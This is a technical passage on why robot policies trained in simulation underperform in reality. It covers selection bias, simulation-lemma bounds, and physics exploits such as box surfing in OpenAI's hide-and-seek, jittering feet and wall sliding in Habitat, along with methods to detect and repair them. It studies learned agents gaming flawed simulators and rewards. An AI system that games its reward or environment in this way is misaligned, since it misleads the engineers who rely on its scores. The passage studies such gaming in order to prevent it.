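The choice does become worse when the simulator is less accurate about some policies than about others. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 policies use an ordinary gait that is truly worth 100, and the simulator scores them with a standard deviation of only 2. The other 100 scrape and slide along the floor. They are truly worth 70, but the contact model handles them badly, so their scores have a standard deviation of 20. The highest score will be about 106 among the ordinary gaits and about 120 among the scraping ones, so the engineer will usually choose a policy worth 70.

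The least realistic assumption is that the errors in the policies' scores are independent. All the policies run on the same simulated floor with the same simulated motors, so a floor with too much grip will inflate the scores of most of the fast gaits together. An error that raises every score equally doesn't change which policy scores highest. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, the highest score among 1,000 policies would average about 116 instead of 132.

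But because similar policies have similar errors in a simulator, training can also find more overrated policies than picking from a list would. If the errors were independent, finding one overrated policy wouldn't help find a more overrated one. When they are correlated, if dragging the toe lightly earns a little extra reward, dragging it harder may earn more, and PPO can increase the error in small steps. It may end up with a policy far more overrated than any in a random sample of 1,000.

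Running more rollouts averages out sensor noise and random pushes, but not the simulator's error, which inflates a given policy's measured performance by the same amount every time.

### The simulation optimisation bias

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) defines a version of this effect for policies that train in several variants of a simulator. Let ξ be a set of physical parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays. The engineer doesn't know their true values but can specify a probability distribution over them. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return of the policy with network weights θ under parameters ξ.

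The ideal policy has the best average return over the whole distribution. In practice, training uses n sets of parameters drawn from the distribution and maximises the average over those:

```
Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) [ J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ) ]
```

The *simulation optimisation bias* is

```
bias = E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ]  −  max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ]
```

where E is the average over random draws of the parameters. The first term is the score that a perfect training run would report, averaged over all the sets of simulators it might have drawn. The second is the best average return that any single policy can really achieve over the distribution.

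The bias can't be negative because of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Taking a maximum is a convex function. The proof is short enough to give in full. Let θ* be the policy that is best over the whole distribution. Whatever simulators the draw produces, the best policy on them scores at least as well as θ* does on them, since θ* is one of the candidates. Averaging over all draws gives

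```
E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ]  ≥  E[ Ĵₙ(θ*) ]  =  J(θ*)  =  max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ]
```

The first equality holds because θ* does not depend on which simulators were drawn, so its sample average is correct on average. The bias is zero only if θ* is always among the best policies for the drawn simulators.

Suppose the real floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough. A cautious gait earns 100 on a slippery floor and 60 on a rough one, while a fast gait earns 60 and 100, so each averages 80. Training on one randomly chosen floor finds the gait that suits it and scores 100, which is 20 above the true average, so the bias is 20. With two random floors, both are the same kind half the time, and the best gait scores 100. Otherwise there is one of each, and either gait scores 80. The expected score is then 90 and the bias is 10. Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected score never rises as the number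 of sampled floors, n, grows, so the bias never rises either.

### Using the bias to decide when to stop

Computing the bias exactly would require the best policy over infinitely many simulators. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate the *optimality gap*, the return that a candidate policy loses compared with the best possible one. They compare the candidate with a policy trained on a particular set of simulators. Because that policy has adapted to its own set, the candidate looks worse than it is. On average, the estimated gap equals the true gap plus the simulation optimisation bias. Neither can be negative, so a small estimated gap means that both are small.

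SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment) first draws five simulators and trains a candidate policy on them with PPO. It then produces 20 reference policies, each by training a copy of the candidate further on freshly drawn simulators. It runs the candidate and each reference policy in that reference policy's simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise. For each pair, the reference policy's return minus the candidate's is one estimate of the gap.

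Sometimes the reference policy does worse than the candidate, because training doesn't reliably find the best policy. SPOTA then searches the other references for a better one and, if there is none, counts the lead as zero. It resamples the collected leads 1,000 times to calculate an upper 95% confidence bound on their mean. Training stops when this bound falls to a threshold the engineer chose. Otherwise SPOTA trains a new candidate on more simulators. Each round needs 21 training runs, so the method takes a lot of computation.

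Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two small laboratory machines. The ball-balancer tilts a plate with two motors to keep a ball at its centre, and the cart-pole moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. The threshold was 50 for the ball-balancer and 60 for the cart-pole, a few percent of the highest possible return, and the final policies had bounds of 46.42 and 55.14. The researchers compared SPOTA with ordinary PPO, trained in one simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values, and with EPOpt, which also trains across randomly varied simulators. They ran all the policies on the machines without further training.

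| | Ball-balancer | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per policy | 40 (8 starting positions, 5 times each) | 10 (1 starting position) |
| Length of each rollout | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| PPO in one simulator | Failed in all but 2 trials | Failed in every trial |
| SPOTA and EPOpt | Succeeded in most cases | Succeeded in most cases |

The PPO policies had solved both tasks in simulation, so their simulated scores were badly misleading, but that doesn't prove that they had exploited an error. Muratore and colleagues suspect that a wrong friction value caused the failure on the ball-balancer, and a policy can fail for that reason without having gained anything from the error. EPOpt also succeeded without a comparable stopping rule, which suggests that most of the improvement over PPO came from varying the simulator. The experiment gives little evidence that stopping at a bound of 50 produces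 a better policy than stopping at some other point.

SPOTA's estimate also assumes that the real machine lies within the distribution of simulators, which nobody can guarantee. All the policies had a larger reality gap on the cart-pole, which Muratore and colleagues attribute to a worn plastic gear that the simulator didn't model. The estimate can miss a fault that every simulator shares. If all the simulators pushed the robot when it dragged its toe, the candidate and reference policies would all learn to drag their toes, and the estimated gap between them could be close to zero.

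### How small errors compound

The *simulation lemma* limits how large the performance gap can be, given the simulator's error in a single step. Published versions use different conventions, and the numbers change accordingly. The version here assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the episode has no time limit, and that the simulator computes the reward correctly but gets the next state wrong. It measures the error by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε for every state and action, then for any policy

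```
| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |  ≤  γ ε / (1 − γ)²
```

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If ε is 0.001, the bound on the gap is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. An error of 0.1% per step thus allows a gap of about 10% of the highest possible return.

The gap can be so large because errors accumulate. At each step, the simulation has at least a 99.9% chance of continuing to match reality, so the chance that the two have diverged after 100 steps can be as high as about 9.5%. The lemma's bound covers the worst case, in which the simulated robot keeps earning 1 per step after they diverge while the real one earns nothing.

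Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the classic formula overstates even this worst case. Its usual proof lets another ε of probability go wrong at every step, including after the simulation and reality have already separated, so the total can exceed 100%. They replace it with

```
| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |  ≤  1/(1 − γ)  −  1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))
```

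This gives 9.0 in the example. The difference matters more for larger errors. At ε = 0.01, the classic formula allows a gap of 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost no limit, while the new one allows 50. Lobel and Parr measure the error as the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance, so an ε of 0.001 here is 0.002 in their paper. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses total variation, but its constant is twice the classic one. It also averages the error over the states that the policy visits in the simulator, instead of using the error at the worst state.

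No bound based on ε alone can be tighter than Lobel and Parr's, because they construct a case that reaches it exactly. Their case can be described with a robot that earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays on its feet. It never falls in the simulator, but in reality it has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up. Its discounted return is 100 in simulation and 91 in reality.

On the real system, a policy trained in the simulator can score up to 18 points out of 100 below the best policy, which is twice the error bound of 9. The gap is this large when the best policy's simulated score is 9 points too low and the trained policy's is 9 points too high, so the two scores are equal in the simulator.

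For most robots these bounds are very loose. They use the largest error over all states and actions, including many that the policy never encounters. They also assume that the robot loses all its future reward after any error, whereas a walking robot that lands slightly off balance usually corrects itself on the next step. And they allow for every error making the simulated reward higher than the real one, although in practice errors partly cancel.

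Total variation also exaggerates small errors in continuous quantities such as joint angles. If a simulator without noise gets a knee angle wrong by a thousandth of a degree, its prediction never exactly matches the real angle, so the distance is 1 and Lobel and Parr's formula allows a gap of 99. For such cases Dann and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted states lie from the real ones. Their bound multiplies this distance by how steeply the expected return changes with the state, so a tiny error in a knee angle adds little to the bound unless the robot is in a position where tiny differences greatly change the return.

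Optimisation can bring the gap between a policy's simulated and real returns much closer to the worst case. A policy that gains reward from a simulator error will keep returning to the state where it occurs, so the error affects the return more than it would in ordinary motion. The errors the policy relies on all raise the simulated return, so they don't cancel out. If the policy also needs the error to stay upright, the real robot may fall and lose the rest of its reward, as in Lobel and Parr's example.

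Dann and colleagues give an upper limit on the performance gap of every policy for a particular simulator. They keep the real environment but replace the task's reward with the simulator's error at each step. The limit is the highest return any policy could achieve under this new reward, multiplied by a constant. Ordinary training doesn't reward errors themselves, so it should approach the limit only where the errors also lead to high task reward.

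### Random error, exploits and misspecified rewards

A robot may perform badly after training in simulation because of an ordinary modelling error, an exploit or a badly written reward, and each has a different remedy. For example, a four-legged robot might carry parcels across a warehouse and earn a reward for every metre it gets closer to the delivery point.

In an example of random simulator error, an engineer enters a parcel's weight as 5 kilograms, but today's parcels weigh 5.4 kilograms. The robot walks as intended but takes 16 seconds instead of the predicted 15. If the parcels had weighed less than 5 kilograms, it would have arrived early.

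An *exploit* is behaviour that scores well only because the simulator permits something that physics or the rules of the real task forbid. For example, if the simulator pushes overlapping objects apart too hard, a policy can learn to wedge the robot's foot under a shelf so that the correction flings the robot down the aisle. A real robot running the same policy wedges its foot under the shelf and doesn't move.

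*Reward misspecification* means that the reward measures something other than what the designer wanted, which can happen even in a faithful simulator. Here the reward depends only on the robot's position and not on the parcel. The policy learns to shake the parcel off at the start, because the robot runs faster without it. The real robot also shakes the parcel off, so it delivers nothing.

| | Real return compared with simulated | What needs to change |
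|---|---|---|
| Random simulator error | Slightly higher or lower | The parameter values, if anything |
| Exploit | Usually much lower | The simulator |
| Reward misspecification | About the same | The reward |

The performance gap can therefore reveal an exploit but not a misspecified reward. The robot that drops its parcel has almost no performance gap, and a more accurate simulator would only train it to drop parcels more effectively. Exploits are more dangerous to the hardware than misspecified rewards, because the robot attempts movements that nobody has seen it make in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that exploits can also endanger people nearby.

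A behavior can be an exploit even if the real robot is physically capable of it. For example, if the warehouse shuts down any robot that enters a pedestrian aisle, and the simulator leaves out that rule, a shortcut through the aisle is an exploit.

A random error can also turn into an exploit during training. A simulated floor with slightly too much grip makes little difference to a normal walk. But if training continues until the robot takes corners at a speed that only the extra grip allows, its score depends on the error.

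Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction between gaming a training signal and breaking the intended constraints of the environment, though they say the categories overlap somewhat. Batra and colleagues' humanoid, which travelled on its hips, is hard to classify without a test on a physical robot. The fault lay in the reward if a real humanoid could move that way, but the motion was an exploit if it depended on faulty contact forces.

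## Exploits of simulated physics

A simulated robot can sometimes gain energy from nowhere or pass through a solid wall, even when every line of the simulator's code looks reasonable. This usually happens because the simulator advances in steps. It calculates the forces at one instant, assumes they stay constant for the next few milliseconds, and checks for collisions only at the end of that time.

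### Energy from integration error

Suppose a weight bounces on a spring without friction. Let x be its distance from the resting position, v its velocity, and ω the speed of the oscillation in radians per second. The spring gives the weight an acceleration of −ω²x, and the energy per kilogram is

```
E = ½ v² + ½ ω² x²
```

In reality E stays constant. The simplest simulation method, explicit Euler integration, calculates the new position and the new velocity from the old ones, using a time step of h seconds:

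```
x_new = x + h v
v_new = v − h ω² x
```

Putting these into the formula for the energy gives

```
E_new = ½ (v − hω²x)² + ½ ω² (x + hv)²
      = (1 + (ωh)²) E
```

because the two terms in xv cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², wherever the weight is in its bounce. At ω = 20 (about three bounces a second) and h = 0.01 seconds, the factor is 1.04. After 100 steps, or one second, the energy has grown by 1.04¹⁰⁰, which is about fifty, and the weight swings seven times as far as it did at the start.

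| Time step | Energy growth in one second at 20 rad/s | At 40 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 50 times | 2.8 million times |
| 5 ms | 7.3 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 ms | 1.5 times | 4.9 times |

A shorter time step reduces the energy growth, but the growth depends even more strongly on how fast the weight oscillates. A policy that can control how quickly a limb moves can therefore control how much energy the error adds.

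Semi-implicit Euler integration makes one small change. It updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to move the weight:

```
v_new = v − h ω² x
x_new = x + h v_new
```

This method keeps the quantity v² + ω²x² − hω²xv exactly constant from step to step. The last term is small, so the energy fluctuates but can't keep growing. In the example above, the energy of a weight released from rest stays between 91% and 111% of its starting value however long the simulation runs. Robot simulators generally update in this order, which takes no extra computation.

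The guarantee fails once ωh exceeds 2. ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II*, a chapter of a physics simulator's manual, describes the method as better at conserving energy than explicit Euler but still unstable for stiff systems, which oscillate very quickly compared with the time step. Contacts are often stiff. If a half-kilogram foot rests on a contact spring of 30,000 newtons per metre, ω is about 245 radians per second, so a 10-millisecond step is too long but a 5-millisecond step is short enough. MuJoCo's documentation describes an optional integrator that stays stable however stiff the parts are but lacks some mathematical conveniences, such as being able to run the motion backwards.

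Explicit Euler adds energy to an oscillation, but an engineer can use it for a long time without noticing, because friction and drag usually remove energy faster than the method adds it. An oscillation with natural frequency ω, simulated with time step h, grows only if ωh is greater than 2ζ, where ζ is the damping ratio (0 means no damping, and 1 is just enough to stop a weight from bouncing). With a damping ratio of 0.2 and a step of 10 milliseconds, oscillations slower than 40 radians per second die away as they should, and faster ones grow.

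One of the oldest recorded exploits dates from 1994, when the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He changed their bodies and controllers together and kept the ones that moved best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) reports that his simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. But when Sims selected for swimming, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated integration errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

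Sims's jumping creatures exploited a separate fault in the code that detects and responds to collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the program threw it into the air. After Sims patched both faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated laws of physics. Evolution changes a controller differently from reinforcement learning, but both favor whatever raises the simulated score.

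### Missed collisions and hard shoves

A simulator that checks for collisions only at the start and end of each time step can let a fast body pass through a thin wall, which programmers call tunnelling. For example, a body moving at 10 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in a 10-millisecond step. If it starts the step 3 centimetres in front of a wall that is 5 centimetres thick, it ends 2 centimetres beyond the wall. It touches nothing at either position, so the simulator finds no collision.

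If the body is treated as a point, about half of all approaches at this speed will pass through the wall, depending on where the last step before the wall ends. A policy that can shift its run-up by a few centimetres can learn to pass through every time. A larger body is less likely to tunnel in this way, because it must travel farther in one step than the wall's thickness plus its own length. To prevent this, the designer can shorten the time step, thicken the wall, or have the simulator check the whole path between successive positions, which takes more computation.

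Detecting the collision late causes a different problem. Suppose a one-kilogram block hits a springy floor at 1 metre per second, and the simulator first notices when the block is already a centimetre deep. With a contact stiffness of 30,000 newtons per metre, the floor pushes back with 300 newtons. Ignoring gravity, one 10-millisecond step of that force changes the block's velocity by

```
300 N × 0.01 s / 1 kg = 3 m/s
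```

The block was moving down at 1 metre per second and now moves up at 2, so its kinetic energy has quadrupled. This happens even with semi-implicit Euler. If the simulator had first detected contact at a depth of half a centimetre, the force would have been 150 newtons and the block would have left at only half a metre per second, losing energy. A policy that controls when a robot's foot lands can favour the impacts that add energy.

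Nick Cheney and colleagues encountered this fault while evolving the shapes of soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used shorter time steps only for robots with many cells, which were assumed to be less stable. According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them out again. The repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

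Cheney's team increased the damping in contacts with the ground, which removes energy from each push from the ground. They also made deep overlaps rarer by raising the minimum size of a robot and adjusting the calculation of the time step so that cells sank in less. The rule for choosing the time step had let a robot's design determine how accurately it was simulated, although the rule had seemed to be only a matter of computing time.

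### Hide-and-seek

The best-known exploits of a physics engine come from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained simulated players to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. Each side had one to three players, and the arena contained movable boxes and two ramps. A player could push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab a nearby object, and lock an object so that the other side couldn't move it.

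An episode lasted 240 steps, and the seekers had to stand still for the first 96. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. The reward did not depend directly on boxes or ramps. Both sides learned with PPO by playing against each other, so whenever one side improved, the other had a harder task.

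In the first versions of the hide-and-seek game, the floor extended forever. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers first added walls around the playing area, then a penalty for leaving it. In the published version, the penalty is 10 for going beyond an 18-metre square. In a simpler version of the game, the players also lost reward for taking objects outside.

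Running forever on an endless floor breaks no law of physics. The exploit was possible because the designers had not written down the rule that players must stay in the arena. Closing the arena did not completely remove the tactic. When Baker and colleagues later took away the walls and limited each team to one player, the hiders went back to running away behind boxes, and training never got beyond its early stages.

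**Box surfing.** Once the arena had a boundary, play developed roughly as Baker and colleagues had hoped. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. The seekers needed another 75 million to learn to push a ramp against a shelter and jump in. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building shelters. The researchers expected training to end at that point.

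But after 380 million total episodes, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, and step onto the box. They then grabbed the box beneath them and rode it across the arena to the hiders' shelter.

The fault was in how the simulator moved players. A person walks by pushing backwards on the floor, which pushes the person forwards. Someone standing on a box pushes on the box instead, and the box pushes back, so together they go nowhere unless the box can push against the floor. The simulator applied a force directly to the player, with no equal and opposite force on anything else, whether or not the player was touching the ground. When the player was holding the box, the force moved them both.

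This shortcut gave reasonable movement on the floor, so it could stay in the program for hundreds of millions of episodes without causing trouble. An engineer watching the policy after 110 million episodes would have seen nothing wrong.

The researchers didn't repair the fault during this training. The hiders countered the exploit by locking every box before they built their shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that this tactic appeared after 458 million episodes. The hiders' reward still continued to fall, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. A programmer could have removed the exploit by allowing the movement force only when a player was touching the floor.

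Whether the simulator needed to be changed to prevent box surfing depends on its purpose. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team hadn't expected the behavior and found it exciting, which makes sense in a study of how competition produces new strategies. If the aim had been to train a real robot to search a room, the last part of training would have taught it a movement no robot could perform.

Varying the training arenas did not prevent box surfing. Baker and colleagues changed the number of players, the boxes and the walls from episode to episode, and found that this variety helped the later strategies to emerge. Box surfing appeared in three of the seven set-ups they compared, the ones with randomly placed walls. All the arenas used the same movement rule, so changing the layout could not stop a policy from exploiting that rule.

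**Ramps through walls.** The hiders also learned to get rid of ramps more permanently by pushing them into a corner of the arena at the right angle, which sent them through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers' explanation that the hiders were abusing MuJoCo's contact physics.

The exact sequence of forces isn't documented, but MuJoCo's soft contacts make it plausible that a ramp could pass through a wall. A player pressing hard on a ramp can increase its overlap with the wall, and in a corner the ramp touches two walls, which push it in different directions. If the ramp gets far enough into a wall, the shortest way out may be on the other side.

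The technology site Packt Hub reports a related trick from OpenAI's list, in which seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards. The paper offers no fix for these contact faults and leaves the design of environments without such behaviour to future research.

### A robot that moved by jittering its feet

The hide-and-seek simulation had no physical counterpart, so nobody could test its exploits on a real machine. The Open Ant is a real four-legged robot with a matching MuJoCo simulation (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026, *The Open Ant*). It is based on a popular simulated benchmark but is about a third of the size, weighs 1.2 kilograms and has two motors in each leg.

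In early experiments, some of the policies that Lupu and colleagues trained in the simulator earned a high reward by jittering the robot's feet. These policies switched the motors rapidly between extreme commands, and the simulated robot slid forward. The same motion did not move the real robot forward. Lupu and colleagues don't give speeds for these runs, so the size of the performance gap is unknown.

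The reward at each step was the distance travelled in the desired direction, which fairly describes the task. Unlike the reward for the T1 humanoid, it did not penalize jerky commands. Such a penalty might have discouraged the jittering, but the robot could still have slid in the simulator.

Lupu and colleagues tested for the fault by sending rapidly changing commands to the simulated motors and watching whether the robot drifted along the ground. They then adjusted two MuJoCo settings, *solref* and *solimp*, which control the softness and damping of contacts, until the commands no longer made the robot slide. The test needs no training and can be repeated whenever someone changes the simulator.

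The simulated controller reacted too strongly to small errors in joint angle, which could make the motion jerky, so the researchers also added a time constant of 0.12 seconds to the motor model. If this works as a simple lag, the joint covers about 63% of the remaining distance to a fixed target in each 0.12 seconds. In the later training runs, the policy issued a new command every 0.12 seconds, so if it reversed the command every time, the joint would swing only 46% as far as commanded. The paper presents the lag as compensation for the overactive controller and doesn't report measuring it on the motors, so the lag may also make some legitimate quick movements too slow.

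Lupu and colleagues had directly measured the friction coefficient, by tilting a plate of the floor material with the robot on it, and the joint stiffness, by pressing a leg onto a kitchen scale. These measurements were not enough to predict whether rapid commands would make the simulated robot slide, because sliding also depends on the softness and damping of the contacts.

The researchers then trained thousands of policies in simulation, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours, and chose roughly ten with simulated speeds from 13 to 23 centimetres per second. Each chosen policy ran on the real robot for ten minutes without further training. All of them made the robot walk in the correct direction with some success, which suggests that none depended entirely on the old exploit.

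However, the policies ranked differently on the robot, where the fastest in simulation came sixth. Some of the change may be chance, since the robot's cable sometimes tangled in its legs and each policy had a single ten-minute run. Smaller simulator errors that favour some gaits over others may also have contributed. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and without results from the early policies it can't show how much the repairs improved transfer.

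### How common exploits are

The cases above span more than thirty years, at least three simulators, and both evolution and reinforcement learning. Exploits have appeared in other simulators too. For example, navigation policies trained in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, learned to slide along walls. Exploits are therefore not specific to one program or learning algorithm. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a particular fault can be exploited, which is useful to anyone whose simulator has the same fault.

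The cases don't show how often training produces an exploit. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and picked 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues' more recent collection has 26, also chosen by its editors. People submit stories about surprising results and not about ordinary training runs, so the collections don't give the total number of runs needed to calculate a rate.

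Exploits also often go unreported. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat such behaviour as an obstacle, fix the bug, and leave it out of the paper. The Open Ant exploit came from preliminary runs that Lupu and colleagues had not otherwise reported. Collections of exploits leave out uneventful runs, so the true rate could be lower than they suggest. It could also be higher than the published literature suggests, because papers leave out many exploits.

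Accounts of OpenAI's hide-and-seek game differ on how often hiders exploited the simulation by running away. Dharna and colleagues write that hiders in the endless arena would always win by doing this. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's account, hiders learned to run away only "in rare cases" when there was no penalty for leaving. These may be different versions of the game, but a reader who knew only one account would get the wrong idea of how easily the exploit appeared.

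OpenAI wrote in its blog post about the game that agents exploit the environment or the physics engine "quite often". Lehman and colleagues think that badly written scores are probably the most common source of surprises in digital evolution, which would put them ahead of physics bugs. Both statements are impressions and neither is based on a count. To estimate how often exploits occur, researchers would need to choose a set of training runs before anyone knew the results and apply the same checks to every trained policy, including the ones that looked normal.

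## Finding an exploit, repairing the simulator and retraining

Aljalbout and colleagues end their recipe for moving a policy onto a robot with a loop: test the policy on the robot, adjust the simulator, and train again. Engineers can remove exploits with a similar loop, and much of it can happen before the robot moves:

1. Detect behaviour that scores suspiciously well or looks physically wrong.
2. Reproduce it and find out which part of the simulator makes it pay.
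3. Change the dynamics, the action limits, the termination conditions or the reward.
4. Retrain the policy in the repaired simulator.
5. Retest it, and keep the old exploit as a test for every later version.

For example, a simulated warehouse robot might learn to wedge its foot under a shelf so that the simulator flings it down the aisle. An engineer notices that the robot covers ten metres in a second, replays the rollout and sees the foot overlapping the shelf. The engineer stops the fling by reducing the speed at which the simulator separates overlapping objects, then trains a new policy. The engineer also saves the old rollout to check that later edits don't bring the fling back.

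### Detecting an exploit

The easiest way to find an exploit is to watch rollouts, starting with the highest-scoring. The training curve can't replace this, because an exploit raises it just as real progress does. One camera angle may not be enough. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged short video clips of a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp objects. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be holding it. The researchers then added visual cues that helped the judges see depth.

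Nobody can watch thousands of rollouts, so a program has to check most of them. Energy gives a useful check, because a robot can't gain more than its motors and its surroundings supply:

```
energy at end − energy at start  ≤  work by motors + work by outside forces
```

Suppose a 30-kilogram robot speeds up from 1 to 4 metres per second within 20 milliseconds. Its kinetic energy rises from 15 to 240 joules. If its motors can supply 2 kilowatts in total, they can add at most 40 joules in that time. Unless something pushed the robot or a spring released stored energy, the other 185 joules came from an error.

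Similar checks can compare each joint's torque and speed with the motor's data sheet, or record how deeply objects overlap. Objects in soft contact always overlap a little, so the engineer can measure the usual depth during ordinary walking and flag any overlap several times deeper.

A check on one physical law can miss violations of another. The box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game might have passed an energy check, because the player's own movement force did the work, but a momentum check would have caught it.

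Running the policy in a second simulator, as the T1 humanoid's developers did, can reveal faults that nobody thought to check for. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes policies trained inside neural networks that imitate a robot's motion. In some of these learned simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a physics simulation. However, a policy can fail in the second simulator because of a difference in friction or timing that isn't a fault in either simulator, and it can pass if both simulators share the fault.

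A short hardware trial tests the policy against the real world, at the risk of damage, so engineers usually want the cheaper checks first. The recording can then help to locate the fault. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the *offline replay error*, which an engineer calculates by feeding the robot's recorded actions into the simulator and comparing the resulting states:

```
replay error = (1/T) Σ ‖ s_sim(t) − s_real(t) ‖²
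```

Here T is the number of time steps, and s_sim and s_real are the simulated and real states. The moment when the two motions separate is often more useful for finding an exploit than the average is. If they agree until a foot touches the shelf, the contact model is the likely cause. The replay can't correct errors as the policy would, so small errors accumulate and a balancing robot may fall over even in a good simulator. Replaying short stretches of the recording reduces this problem.

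### Finding the part that pays

To study an exploit, an engineer has to reproduce it, which requires the starting state, the random seed and the policy. Some simulators running on graphics processors give slightly different results each time, so reproducing the exploit may take several attempts. Recording each reward term separately shows which one the behaviour raises. The engineer can then change one part of the simulator at a time and rerun the same policy without further training.

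| Change | Likely cause if the suspicious gain disappears |
|---|---|
| Halve the time step | Integration error or a missed collision |
| Change contact stiffness or damping | Contact forces |
| Enforce the motor's real torque limits | The motor model |
| Switch off a convenience, such as automatic recovery from collisions | That convenience |

A lower score alone doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting the part that changed. The change may have made the task harder for every policy, so the engineer also needs to test a policy that never had the chance to learn the exploit.

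### Wall sliding in Habitat

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) examined whether a navigation model that beats another in simulation also beats it on a real robot, and used the robot tests to trace a fault in the indoor simulator Habitat.

They trained nine models with reinforcement learning, for 500 million steps each. The models differed in their visual input (colour images, depth images, or depth estimated from colour) and in the settings of the training simulator. Each model received the distance and direction to a goal and could turn 30 degrees left or right, move forward 25 centimetres, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

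The real tests used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles in three layouts. The researchers scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into Habitat, so every real run had a simulated counterpart with the same start and goal. Nine models each ran five routes per layout, three times each, which made 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

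Besides the success rate, they measured *success weighted by path length* (SPL), which also rewards short routes:

```
SPL = average over episodes of  S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)
```

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest possible path, and p is the length of the path taken. A robot that reaches every goal by a path twice as long as necessary has an SPL of 0.5.

To compare the two worlds, Kadian and colleagues introduced the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC). If xᵢ is model i's score in simulation, yᵢ is its score on the robot, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models, then

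```
SRCC = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]
```

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. A value of 1 means that the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means that the simulated score is little help in predicting the real one. The SRCC doesn't measure the performance gap. If a simulator adds 20 points to every model's score, every model has a gap of 20 points, but the SRCC doesn't change. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a low SRCC is a problem even when the policies do well on the robot, because the engineer can't tell from simulation whether the next change will help.

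Kadian and colleagues first used the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a simulation-only navigation contest, with adjustments to match the robot. The SRCC was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for the success rate. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success rates on the robot varied widely.

One cause was that Habitat slid a model along the wall when it drove into one. A model that took a 25-centimetre step into a wall at an angle of 30 degrees would still advance about 22 centimetres if the simulator kept the part of the movement that runs along the wall. The real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact.

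Sliding also distorted the path length. Habitat measured a straight line from the start of each step to its end, even if that line cut through the wall. The measured path could therefore be shorter than the shortest possible one. The SPL formula hides this because it gives any such path the maximum score. An automatic check for successful episodes with p smaller than ℓ would have exposed it.

Habitat let agents slide along walls by design. Many simulators and game engines do the same, because it makes movement smoother for a person at the controls.

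Kadian and colleagues then retested the same nine models, without retraining them, with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. Correlations were highest with sliding off and no movement error. The contest settings also had no movement error, so the comparison below isolates the effect of sliding. The last two rows are averages of their results for the nine models.

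| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models ranked in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Average SPL in simulation | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Average SPL on the robot | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The improvement is large, but the exact figures are uncertain. With nine models, a correlation of 0.18 has a standard 95% confidence interval of about −0.55 to 0.75. The researchers also chose the best of 22 settings using the same models and room for which they reported results, so the new correlations are probably somewhat too high. But the correlation is not the only reason to switch sliding off, since the real robot stops when it hits a wall.

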